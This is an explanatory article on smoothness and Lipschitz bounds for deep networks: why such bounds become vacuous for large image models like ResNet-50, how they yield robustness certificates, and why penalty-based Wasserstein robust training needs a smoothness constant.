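# Smoothness bounds for deep networks, why they become vacuous, and what robust training does instead

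## Lipschitz constants, smoothness constants and what they certify

A smoothness bound for a neural network is a proven limit on how fast the network's gradient can change as its input changes. Robust training aims to build networks that keep working when someone tampers with their inputs, and some of its methods have mathematical guarantees that hold only if a setting of the method exceeds this bound. Researchers can compute useful bounds for small networks, but for networks of the size used on photographs, the bounds anyone can prove are too large to guarantee anything in practice. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change, and the smoothness constant limits how fast its gradient can change. A short argument turns either constant into a guarantee.

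### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each color, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin over another class is the correct class's score minus that class's score. For example, a picture of a cat that scores 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog" has a margin of 5 over "dog".

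The network computes its scores in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each resulting number. A common choice in image networks is ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which has fifty layers of weights: one initial layer, 16 residual blocks of three layers each, and one final layer. Each block computes a correction F(x) to its input x and outputs F(x) + x. The network's input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Its output is 1,000 scores, one for each class in the ImageNet collection of photographs.

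A network can be accurate on ordinary pictures and fail on pictures that look the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter the prediction. They found a barely visible one for every sample and every network they tried. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but the networks still classified half of them correctly. The harmful changes therefore lie in a few special directions that random testing will almost never hit.

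Testing a network against known attacks doesn't show how it would fare against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction or, in some training methods, that none raises the average loss above a stated value. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being robust from being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify but may not be robust, because a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. For ReLU networks, deciding whether any perturbation of a given size changes the prediction is NP-complete, and no known method does it in reasonable time for large networks. Researchers are therefore interested in cruder quantities that are easier to bound.

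### The two constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope. The function sin(3x) has slope 3cos(3x), which never exceeds 3 in size, so its Lipschitz constant is 3.

For a function with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and for ResNet-50 it has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measures how steep the function is at a given input. The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable network is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs.

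The smoothness constant is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, or of the Jacobian when a function has several outputs. It limits curvature, so *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) calls it the "curvature constant". The slope of sin(3x) changes at the rate −9sin(3x), so the function's smoothness constant is 9.

Neither constant determines the other. The straight line 3x has Lipschitz constant 3 and smoothness constant 0. The parabola x² has smoothness constant 2 but no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 but no finite smoothness constant, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Its slopes at −t and t differ by 1 and the points are 2t apart, so the ratio of slope change to distance is 1/(2t), which grows without limit as t shrinks. A network built from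 ReLUs generally has no finite smoothness constant either.

In the theory of how networks train, "smoothness" usually describes how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the weights change, whereas in robustness it refers to changes in the input. For example, the score w²x, with weight w and input x, is linear in x, so its smoothness constant in the input is 0, but it is quadratic in w, with second derivative 2x. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, assume a separate constant for each, and their robust training method requires a penalty larger than the input constant. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, objected that the constants this method requires are "usually unavailable or infinite".

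### Global and local constants, upper and lower bounds

A global constant holds over all possible inputs, while a local constant covers only a neighborhood of one input and can be far smaller. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, so its global Lipschitz constant is 1. Between 1.5 and 2.5 its slope stays below 0.19. Entesari and colleagues also use an intermediate "anchored" constant, which fixes one of the two points in the definition and lets the other vary. For tanh anchored at 2, it is below 0.582. An anchored constant is enough to certify a particular picture, because the certificate only compares that picture with altered versions of it.

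Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give a good argument for using local Lipschitz constants instead of a global one. They point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes. Its global constant reflects only those sharp transitions, however far they are from the images that matter.

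Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so researchers bound both global and local constants from above and below. An upper bound is a proven ceiling on the constant, and a lower bound is a value that the function demonstrably reaches at some tested input. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use the simplest version of each. For the lower bound, they evaluate the Jacobian at many inputs and keep the largest spectral norm. For the upper bound, they multiply upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers.

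In one experiment, they trained a ReLU classifier with three classes on points in a square and obtained a lower bound of 135.8 and an upper bound of 389.1. Because there were only two input variables, they could check these bounds by sampling the whole square densely. The largest norm among a million points was 144.2, which is close to the lower bound and a little over a third of the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is much larger in deeper networks.

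### From margin to certificate

Take a picture x of class y that the network classifies correctly, and pick some other class i. Let g(x) be the score of y minus the score of i, so that g(x) = m, the margin, which is positive. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, or any upper bound on it. A perturbation δ can lower g by at most L times its own length:

g(x + δ) ≥ m − L · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < m/L, so no perturbation shorter than m/L can raise the score of class i above that of class y. The smallest m/L over all other classes is a radius within which the prediction cannot change. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) state the guarantee in this form in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They use a local constant for each class, which is valid as long as the perturbation stays inside the neighborhood the constant covers.

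Researchers often bound the constant of the whole score vector instead of the constants of score differences. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the radius is then m/(√2 · L). The √2 comes from the case in which one score falls by 1 and a rival rises by 1, which moves the score vector by √2 and closes the gap between the two scores by 2.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes very little compute, because a single run of the network gives the margin. The certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighborhood.

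With m = 5 and L = 10, the radius is 0.5. If color values run from 0 to 1, changing a single value by almost half its range cannot change the prediction. The guarantee is modest for large pictures, though, because a change of the same total length spread evenly over all 150,528 inputs of ResNet-50 moves each value by only about 0.0013.

With a margin of 5 and L = 10²⁷, the order of magnitude of Khromov and Singh's upper bound for ResNet-50 before training, the certified radius is 5 × 10⁻²⁷. Digital images often use 8 bits per color value, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The smallest possible brightness step is then 1/255, or about 0.004. That is nearly 10²⁴ times the certified radius, so the only 8-bit image inside the radius is the original. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too large to guarantee anything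 of practical use. At the same margin, L would have to fall to about 1,275 for the certificate to reach one brightness step in one color value.

The comparison with brightness steps is a reasonable standard. Tsuzuku and colleagues reported that earlier certificates from global constants did not meet it, even for small networks.

However, a vacuous bound is not evidence that the network is fragile. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that small upper bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not imply that any exist. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that the certificate can be too small because the upper bound may be far above the true constant, and because even the true constant describes only the worst case.

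Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes, using a small image network with ordinary training. Their upper bound was 39.9 times their estimate of the global constant, which was 1.13 times the local one. The shortest perturbation that an attack found was 1.82 times the radius from the local constant. They estimated the true constants with lower bounds, so the 39.9 may be too high. Still, nearly all of the loss seems to come from the bound rather than from the network or the worst-case reasoning.

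A smoothness constant gives a certificate as well. The Lipschitz argument allows for the score difference g to fall at the maximum rate L from the very first step. The gradient at x gives a better starting point, because its length s is the fastest rate at which g can begin to fall. The smoothness constant of g, call it M, then limits how much that rate can grow on the way:

g(x + δ) ≥ m − s · ‖δ‖ − (M/2) · ‖δ‖².

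Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for the length gives the radius (√(s² + 2Mm) − s)/M. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, obtained certificates from curvature bounds by convex optimization. Entesari and colleagues later derived this closed form and worked out when it gives a larger radius than m/L. With m = 5 and L = 10 as before, and s = 4, it does so whenever M is below 24. At M = 10, for example, it certifies a radius of 0.68 instead of 0.5. Because of the square root, the radius shrinks more slowly than M grows, but at M = 10²⁷ it is still only about 10⁻¹³.

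### Estimates from sampling

The radius m/L is a certificate only if L is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. Lower bounds are easier to get than good upper bounds and are often closer to the true constant, but they can be too small, which makes the radius too large. Suppose the true constant is 50 and the steepest slope that sampling finds is 10. With a margin of 5, the formula gives a radius of 0.5, while the Lipschitz argument supports only 0.1.

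A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant can still expose fragility. If the Jacobian at some tested input has spectral norm 1,000, a tiny step in the worst direction changes the scores by about 1,000 times its length, which may flip the prediction where the margin is small. A successful attack is more direct evidence because it gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. A robustness guarantee requires a lower bound on that size, which failed attacks cannot provide, however many there are.

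Weng and colleagues' CLEVER is the best-known attempt to use sampling to find a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool a network. It measures gradients at random points near an image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, answered that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. It places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, which rounds every input value to one of 255 levels per unit. The output is constant between steps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust, although it is as easy to fool as before.

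A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it violates the method's assumptions. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. This makes the constant finite but very large, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance that a sample lands on any of them arbitrarily small.

The construction is artificial, and the three-class experiment in the square shows that sampling can come close on a network that wasn't designed to make it fail. But the same failure can happen by accident. A sigmoid unit's output levels off at both ends, and far out on these flat parts, computer arithmetic may round the gradient to exactly zero, which CLEVER has no way to detect.

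## Why penalty-based robust training needs a smoothness constant

A margin certificate applies to a network after training, but Sinha and colleagues wanted guarantees that also cover the training. Their method trains the network on deliberately altered examples so that its average loss stays low when an adversary changes the data. The proofs require the penalty parameter γ to exceed the smoothness constant of the loss.

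The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. A standard formula turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

### Worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples, while distributionally robust optimization minimizes the highest average loss over a set of distributions close to the data. Sinha and colleagues measure closeness by how much the examples must change. They choose a function c(z, z₀), typically the squared distance, to measure the size of the change from example z₀ to z. The Wasserstein distance W_c(P, Q) is the smallest average value of c among all the ways to turn distribution Q into distribution P.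 The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the data contains every distribution that an adversary can produce by changing examples while keeping the average value of c at most ρ.

Suppose the data are 100 images, the cost is the squared distance and ρ is 0.01. The adversary can move every image by a distance of 0.1, or move only one image by a distance of 1.

The cost function also determines which changes the adversary can make. For example, an infinite cost for changing labels restricts the adversary to changing images, and an infinite cost for changing pixels outside a small region restricts the attack to that patch.

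*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) describes the worst-case average loss over such a ball as intractable in general. The adversary can split its budget among the examples in infinitely many ways, and a deep network's loss is a complicated function of each example.

### Replacing the budget with a price

A duality formula splits the problem into a separate one for each example. Instead of a total budget, the adversary faces a price γ per unit of cost. The robust surrogate of an example z₀ is the most the adversary can gain at that price:

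φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) },

where ℓ is the loss. Writing E_P for the average under P, the formula is

max over P with W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_Q[φ_γ] }.

The left side can't exceed the right. If the adversary moves z₀ to z, the definition of the surrogate gives ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z₀) + γ · c(z, z₀). The average cost of the moves is at most ρ, so the average loss is at most the average surrogate plus γρ. This holds for every γ. It is harder to prove that the best γ makes the two sides equal.

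Sinha and colleagues took this result from earlier work by Blanchet and Murthy and added their own proof for convex, continuous costs. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended it to arbitrary transport costs and measurable losses, under a technical condition. The formula therefore holds without a smooth loss, but smoothness matters for computing φ_γ, which requires finding the maximum over z.

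The method fixes the penalty γ in advance and trains the network to minimize the average surrogate, so the user does not choose the budget ρ. After training, the ρ that corresponds to this γ is the average transport cost of the perturbations that attain the maxima. Sinha and colleagues call this the achieved level of robustness. A larger γ means smaller perturbations and less robustness.

### The training algorithm

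Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw an example z₀ from the training data.
2. Starting at z₀, climb the function ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) by gradient ascent. This search is the inner maximization, and its result is a perturbed example ẑ. Sinha and colleagues used 15 ascent steps in their experiments.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at ẑ with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step downhill.

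The third part treats ẑ as fixed, although changing the weights would also move the maximum. This is valid because the function is flat at its maximum, so a slight shift in z has no first-order effect on the surrogate. The argument requires ẑ to be the unique maximum.

Training this way took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training. Those methods usually follow the same loop but limit each perturbation to a fixed size instead of penalizing its size. The function they maximize is generally not concave, so the search can stop at a lower local maximum and miss the worst perturbation. A large enough penalty on distance can remove these lower maxima.

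### Why γ must exceed L

Let L be the smoothness constant of the loss with respect to the input. The loss can then rise above its tangent at any point z only by a limited amount:

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ∇ℓ(z) · (z′ − z) + (L/2) · ‖z′ − z‖².

Sinha and colleagues assume that the cost is 1-strongly convex in z, which means that it curves upward at a rate of at least 1 in every direction. Half the squared distance, ½‖z − z₀‖², has a curvature of exactly 1. With z₀ held fixed, such a cost satisfies

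c(z′) ≥ c(z) + ∇c(z) · (z′ − z) + ½ · ‖z′ − z‖².

Write h(z) for ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀), the function that the inner maximization climbs. Multiplying the second inequality by γ and subtracting it from the first gives

h(z′) ≤ h(z) + ∇h(z) · (z′ − z) − ((γ − L)/2) · ‖z′ − z‖².

If γ is greater than L, the last term is negative everywhere except at z. If the gradient of h is zero at z, the middle term vanishes, so h is lower at every other point. Any point with zero gradient is therefore the only global maximum. Functions that satisfy such an inequality are strongly concave, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size always converges to their maximum.

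Gradient ascent also finds the maximum quickly when γ is well above L. If the penalty is γ/2 times the squared distance from z₀ and the step size is 1/γ, each step replaces z with z₀ + ∇ℓ(z)/γ. Because ∇ℓ changes by at most L times the distance between two points, each step multiplies the distance to the maximum by at most L/γ. At γ = 2L, 15 steps reduce that distance by a factor of at least 32,768. At γ = 1.1L, the guaranteed reduction after 15 steps is only a factor of about 4.

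The threshold for γ depends on how the cost is scaled. The plain squared distance ‖z − z₀‖² has curvature 2, so subtracting γ times it removes 2γ of curvature, and γ only has to exceed L/2. Sinha and colleagues state their theory for 1-strongly convex costs but use the plain squared distance in their experiments, so the factor of 2 matters when comparing their penalties with a smoothness bound.

Some costs have no threshold. Many attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel, and the matching cost is the square of that largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.1, changing another by 0.05 doesn't change the cost, so the cost is flat in that direction and can't cancel any curvature of the loss. Sinha and colleagues give a different search procedure for this cost, but it is a heuristic and lacks the guarantee.

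The condition γ > L is sufficient for h to be concave, but it is often stricter than necessary. L limits curvature in both directions, though only upward curvature of the loss can create extra peaks. L also covers all inputs, including ones the search never comes near. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that computes the second derivatives of the loss at each training example. If the check fails at an example, h isn't concave there, but passing shows concavity only at the points tested. In their MNIST experiments, most but not all of the training images passed.

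### A one-variable example

Take the loss az + (L/2)z² with a > 0, the starting point z₀ = 0 and the cost z²/2. The function to climb is

h(z) = az − ((γ − L)/2) · z².

For γ > L this is an upside-down parabola. Its peak is at z = a/(γ − L), and its height there is a²/(2(γ − L)). The height is the surrogate gain, the amount by which the surrogate exceeds the loss at the starting point. For γ = L, h is a rising straight line, and for γ < L it curves upward, so it has no finite maximum in either case. With a = 1 and L = 10, the values are:

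| γ | Perturbation | Surrogate gain | Cost of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10.1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 10 or less | no finite maximum | no finite maximum | no finite maximum |

The duality formula also holds in this example. With a budget of ρ = 0.005, the adversary can move z to 0.1, where the loss is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. At γ = 20, γρ plus the surrogate is also 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Other values of γ give valid but higher upper bounds, such as 0.555 at γ = 11 and about 5 at γ = 1,000.

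An overestimate of L therefore weakens robust training. If the true constant is 10 but the best provable bound is 10,000, a user who wants the guarantee must set γ above 10,000. The perturbation shrinks to about 0.0001, and training hardly differs from ordinary training. The same happens in any number of dimensions. When the penalty is γ times half the squared distance, the perturbation is never longer than s/(γ − L), where s is the length of the loss gradient at the original example.

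On real images the maximum is always finite, because pixel values have a limited range. But in practice, when γ is too small, h may have several peaks, and gradient ascent may climb one that isn't the highest.

### The convergence theorem

Sinha and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges at the same rate as ordinary training. Besides L, the theorem uses three other smoothness constants. L_θθ limits how fast the loss gradient in the weights changes as the weights change, L_θz how fast it changes as the input changes, and L_zθ how fast the gradient in the input changes as the weights change. If γ > L, the surrogate is a smooth function of the weights, with smoothness constant

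L_φ = L_θθ + L_θz · L_zθ / (γ − L).

Let F be the average surrogate as a function of the weights, T the number of training steps and ε the most by which the inner search falls short of the true maximum. In Sinha and colleagues' later revision, which has Riccardo Volpi as a fourth author, the theorem bounds the expected value of ‖∇F‖², averaged over the training steps, by

4σ · √(L_φ · Δ / T) + 4 · L_θz² · ε / (γ − L).

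Here σ² bounds how much the gradient varies across examples, and Δ is at least the gap between F's starting and lowest values. The theorem requires a suitable step size and T of at least L_φ · Δ/σ². The original version had the same form with somewhat smaller constants.

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The second term doesn't shrink with more training, because it comes from the unfinished inner searches. Both terms can grow without limit as γ approaches L from above. The theorem guarantees weights at which the average surrogate is nearly flat, which may be a local minimum or a saddle point rather than the best weights. Standard theory guarantees no more than this for ordinary training of deep networks.

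### The distributional certificate

Once training has finished, the duality formula provides a certificate. For any budget ρ and any price γ, the average loss over every distribution in the Wasserstein ball is at most

γρ + the average surrogate.

This bound is exact when ρ equals the average transport cost of the perturbations that attain the surrogates. For other values of ρ, it's valid but looser, unless the user recomputes the surrogates with a better penalty weight.

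The bound applies to whatever dataset the user computes it on. To extend it to the population the training data came from, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term. This term shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but grows with the variety of functions the network could represent. They concede that for deep networks it may be too large to be practical in security-critical applications, and they leave it out of their plots of the certificate. They also point out that a certificate computed on a test set needs no error term, but it covers only that test set and distributions near it.

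In experiments on MNIST and artificial two-dimensional data, the certificate stayed above the measured worst-case loss on test data. On the artificial data, it was almost exact near the achieved level of robustness. This is encouraging, but the certificate and the measured worst case both relied on the same kind of gradient search, so comparing them can't reveal a peak in the loss that both searches missed.

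Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, tested the certificate on a problem where L was computable. They used two overlapping clouds of points in the plane and small networks with the smooth ELU activation, and shifted all the points by the same vector. The certificate was close to the true average loss for tiny shifts but soon became vacuous as the shifts grew. It also loosened as networks became wider or deeper.

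A certificate based on the Hellinger distance uses only the average and variance of a bounded loss, so it scales to networks for ImageNet. It doesn't replace methods that need a smoothness constant, though, because the Hellinger distance depends on how much two distributions overlap. If every image in a finite dataset changes slightly, the old and new datasets may have no image in common, and the distance is then 1, its maximum, however small the changes were. The certificate is better suited to changes in how often each kind of example occurs.

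### Average loss and individual images

The certificate bounds the average loss, so it doesn't show that any particular prediction is stable. With 100 images and ρ = 0.01, the adversary may use the whole perturbation budget on one image and change its predicted class, while the average loss barely increases. A margin certificate shows that the prediction for one image is stable but gives no information about the others.

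A certified average loss limits the number of errors. When the network misclassifies an image, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69. If the certified average is 0.1, the adversary can make the network wrong on at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the data. The certificate doesn't identify which images those are. A certified average of 0.69 or more doesn't rule out every prediction being wrong.

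In another respect, the distributional guarantee is stronger, because it also covers an adversary with a separate budget of ρ for each image. This adversary uses at most ρ on average, so it stays inside the Wasserstein ball. Chu describes both adversaries using one family of Wasserstein distances with an exponent p. A larger p penalizes large individual moves more heavily, and at p = ∞ each example has its own limit. For a given radius, the worst-case average loss never increases as p grows. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) likewise links standard adversarial training to the case p = ∞.

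The surrogate can also certify a single image, because the duality formula applies to a dataset that contains only that image. The loss is then at most γρ + φ_γ(z₀) for every perturbation with transport cost at most ρ. If this bound is below 0.69 and the network classifies the image correctly, no such perturbation can change the prediction. This certificate also depends on finding the true maximum in φ_γ.

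### When the search misses the maximum

The certificate is an upper bound only if the computed surrogate is at least as large as the true one. Gradient ascent evaluates h only at the points it visits, so any error in its estimate of the maximum is an underestimate, which makes the computed certificate too low.

The loss 1 − cos(3z) has smoothness constant 9. In this example, the starting point is z₀ = 0, the cost is z²/2, and γ = 2, well below the threshold. The loss has its minimum at zero, where its gradient is also zero, so gradient ascent never moves and the computed surrogate is 0. For a budget of ρ = 0.36, the supposed certificate is 2 × 0.36 + 0 = 0.72. But the adversary can move z to about 0.85 within this budget and raise the loss to 1.83. The true surrogate is about 1.11, so the correct bound is 0.72 + 1.11 = 1.83. With γ = 9, z = 0 does maximize the penalized loss, and the certificate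 of 3.24 is valid, though loose.

Starting the search from a random point near zero would solve the problem in this example. For an image with thousands of inputs, restarts make a missed peak less likely, but they can't rule one out.

When γ > L, even an unfinished search yields a valid certificate. Strong concavity implies that the true maximum exceeds h(ẑ) by at most

‖∇h(ẑ)‖² / (2(γ − L)).

Adding this amount to the computed value gives a proven upper bound on the surrogate. But the correction needs a proven upper bound on L, so an estimate from sampled gradients is not enough.

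Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that for small γ their method "becomes a heuristic like other methods". Training with a small γ may still produce a robust network, but the certificate no longer proves that the network is robust.

### ReLU networks

ReLU networks generally have no finite smoothness constant, so no value of γ meets the condition. A loss with a single kink shows the problem. Suppose the loss is max(0, z), the starting point is a small distance t to the left of zero, and the cost is again half the squared distance. The loss is flat at the starting point, so gradient ascent doesn't move, and the computed surrogate is 0. But if t is less than 1/(2γ), the maximum lies on the other side of the kink, and the true surrogate is 1/(2γ) − t. Raising γ makes the error smaller and limits it to starting points nearer the kink, but no finite γ eliminates it.

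Sinha and colleagues also prove that for ReLU networks, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. Their proof builds on work by Katz and colleagues and has two steps:

- The first step replaces the maximization with a yes-or-no question: is there an allowed perturbation that raises the loss to at least b? Katz and colleagues showed how to use answers to such questions to solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The weights of the network encode the formula.
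- The second step observes that anyone who could compute the maximum loss could answer the question at once, by comparing the maximum with b. Finding the maximum is therefore at least as hard as answering the question.

The result shows only that hard networks exist, and networks trained on photographs may not be among them. It also concerns perturbations that keep each input value within a fixed range, whereas the training method penalizes distance. Sinha and colleagues cite it as evidence that the penalized problem is hard too, but their proof doesn't cover that version directly.

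A smooth activation such as ELU gives the network a finite L over a bounded range of inputs, but that alone doesn't make the search easy. A smooth function can approximate a ReLU as closely as desired by bending very sharply near zero, which makes its smoothness constant very large. The guarantee requires setting γ above L, so it is useful only when L is small enough that the penalty still allows perturbations large enough to matter.

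### Certificates without an inner search

Strong concavity also yields a certificate that needs no gradient ascent. If the search stops immediately at z₀ and the cost is half the squared distance, the correction formula shows that the surrogate is at most ℓ(z₀) + s²/(2(γ − L)), where s is again the length of the loss gradient at z₀. Putting this into the duality formula and choosing the best γ gives the bound

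average loss + G · r + (L/2) · r².

Here r = √(2ρ) is the root-mean-square distance the adversary may move the examples, and G is the root-mean-square length of the loss gradient over the data. In the one-variable example with ρ = 0.005, r is 0.1. The bound adds 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 to the original loss of 0 and is again exact.

Without its last term, this is a common first-order estimate of the worst-case loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same gradient term from a dual problem and notes that gradient penalties have been useful in adversarial training. Chu warns that the estimate is accurate only as the budget approaches zero and isn't a true upper bound. Adding (L/2) · r² makes it an upper bound, provided that L is a proven smoothness bound.

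A Lipschitz constant offers another way. If the loss has Lipschitz constant K, the worst-case average is at most

average loss + K · r.

This bound doesn't involve the smoothness constant, so it also applies to ReLU networks. Chu notes that it is often conservative, because K is a global constant. The smoothness bound is lower when G + (L/2) · r is less than K, so if L is very large, it is lower only for very small perturbations. But K also has to be proved for the whole network, and the proof usually starts with the individual layers.

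## Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer

A network is a series of simple operations, and the Lipschitz constant of each is much easier to bound than that of the whole network. Two rules combine these constants into an upper bound for the network. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) traces the first bound of this kind to Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples.

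### The composition rule and the sum rule

Suppose a network applies g and then f, with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂. If two inputs are a distance d apart, g's outputs are at most L₁ · d apart, so f's outputs are at most L₂ · L₁ · d apart. Constants therefore multiply under composition:

Lip(f ∘ g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g).

If the network instead adds the outputs of f and g, the triangle inequality gives

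‖(f + g)(x) − (f + g)(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (L₂ + L₁) · ‖x − x′‖,

so constants add. If it places the two outputs side by side in a longer vector, the squares of the distances add, and the constant is at most √(L₁² + L₂²).

All three rules can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. Suppose g stretches the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, while f stretches the second by 10 and leaves the first alone. Their composition stretches every vector by 10, but the composition rule gives a bound of 100. The functions 3x and −3x add up to zero, which has Lipschitz constant 0, but the sum rule gives 6.

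Now take a network with no shortcuts, whose layers have weight matrices W₁ to W_k and whose activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1. The composition rule gives the product of spectral norms:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm extends this bound to any function that software can differentiate automatically, provided each step has bounded derivatives. Working from input to output, it multiplies the bound of each quantity entering a step by the maximum size of the step's derivative with respect to that quantity, then adds the results. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove a similar formula for networks with shortcuts. It multiplies the constants along each path from input to output, then adds the products.

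Every operation in ResNet-50 has a finite Lipschitz constant, but some operations in other networks do not. Self-attention, the central operation in language models, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its steepness grows with the size of the input and has no upper limit.

### The parts of a ResNet

A dense layer computes Wx + b. The bias b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly the spectral norm of W.

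A convolution slides small filters across the image and computes the same weighted sum of neighboring values at every position. This is also a linear operation, so its constant is the spectral norm of a matrix, but that matrix is enormous. The first layer of a ResNet has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and three colors, or 9,408 weights. For a 224 by 224 image, *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the size of the corresponding matrix as 802,816 rows by 150,528 columns, or about 121 billion entries. The number of rows matches filters that move two pixels at a time, as a ResNet's do, and each produce a 112 by 112 grid of outputs. Filters that moved one pixel at a time would give a matrix with four times as many rows, including every row of the ResNet's matrix. Removing rows can't increase a spectral norm, so a bound for the larger matrix also holds for the ResNet's layer.

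Batch normalization rescales each channel, which is the grid of outputs from one filter. During training the scale depends on the other images in the batch, but at test time the network uses fixed averages, so the operation is linear. It multiplies channel i by aᵢ/√(vᵢ + τ), where aᵢ is a learned scale, vᵢ is the channel's average variance during training and τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of these multipliers.

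Batch normalization multiplies a low-variance channel by a large factor, so it can undo the effect of keeping the convolution weights small. Tsuzuku and colleagues observed this in training methods that limit the weights but ignore normalization. They also recommend treating a convolution and the normalization after it as one linear operation. For example, if the convolution stretches one channel by 10 and another by 1, and normalization multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the separate Lipschitz constants are 10 and 1, with a product of 10, but the combined operation has a constant of 1.

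Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives it a constant of 1, as do Scaman and Virmaux, but in Euclidean distance this is correct only if the windows don't overlap. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove a bound of √n when a value can lie in up to n windows. ResNet-50 uses 3 by 3 windows that move two positions at a time, so a value can lie in up to four of them and the bound is 2. The constant equals this bound, because when a value is the largest in all four windows, raising it by 0.1 raises four outputs by 0.1 and moves the output vector by 0.2.

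Near its end, ResNet-50 averages each channel over a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 values has a weight of 1/49, and the vector of these weights has length 1/7, which is the Lipschitz constant of the averaging.

A residual block outputs F(x) + x. The shortcut, which passes x on unchanged, has constant 1, so the sum rule bounds the block by

1 + Lip(F),

where the composition rule bounds Lip(F), the constant of the block's branch. The ReLU after the addition has constant 1 and changes nothing. In four of ResNet-50's 16 blocks the output has a different shape from the input, so the shortcut contains a convolution with its own normalization. The constant of that shortcut then replaces the 1.

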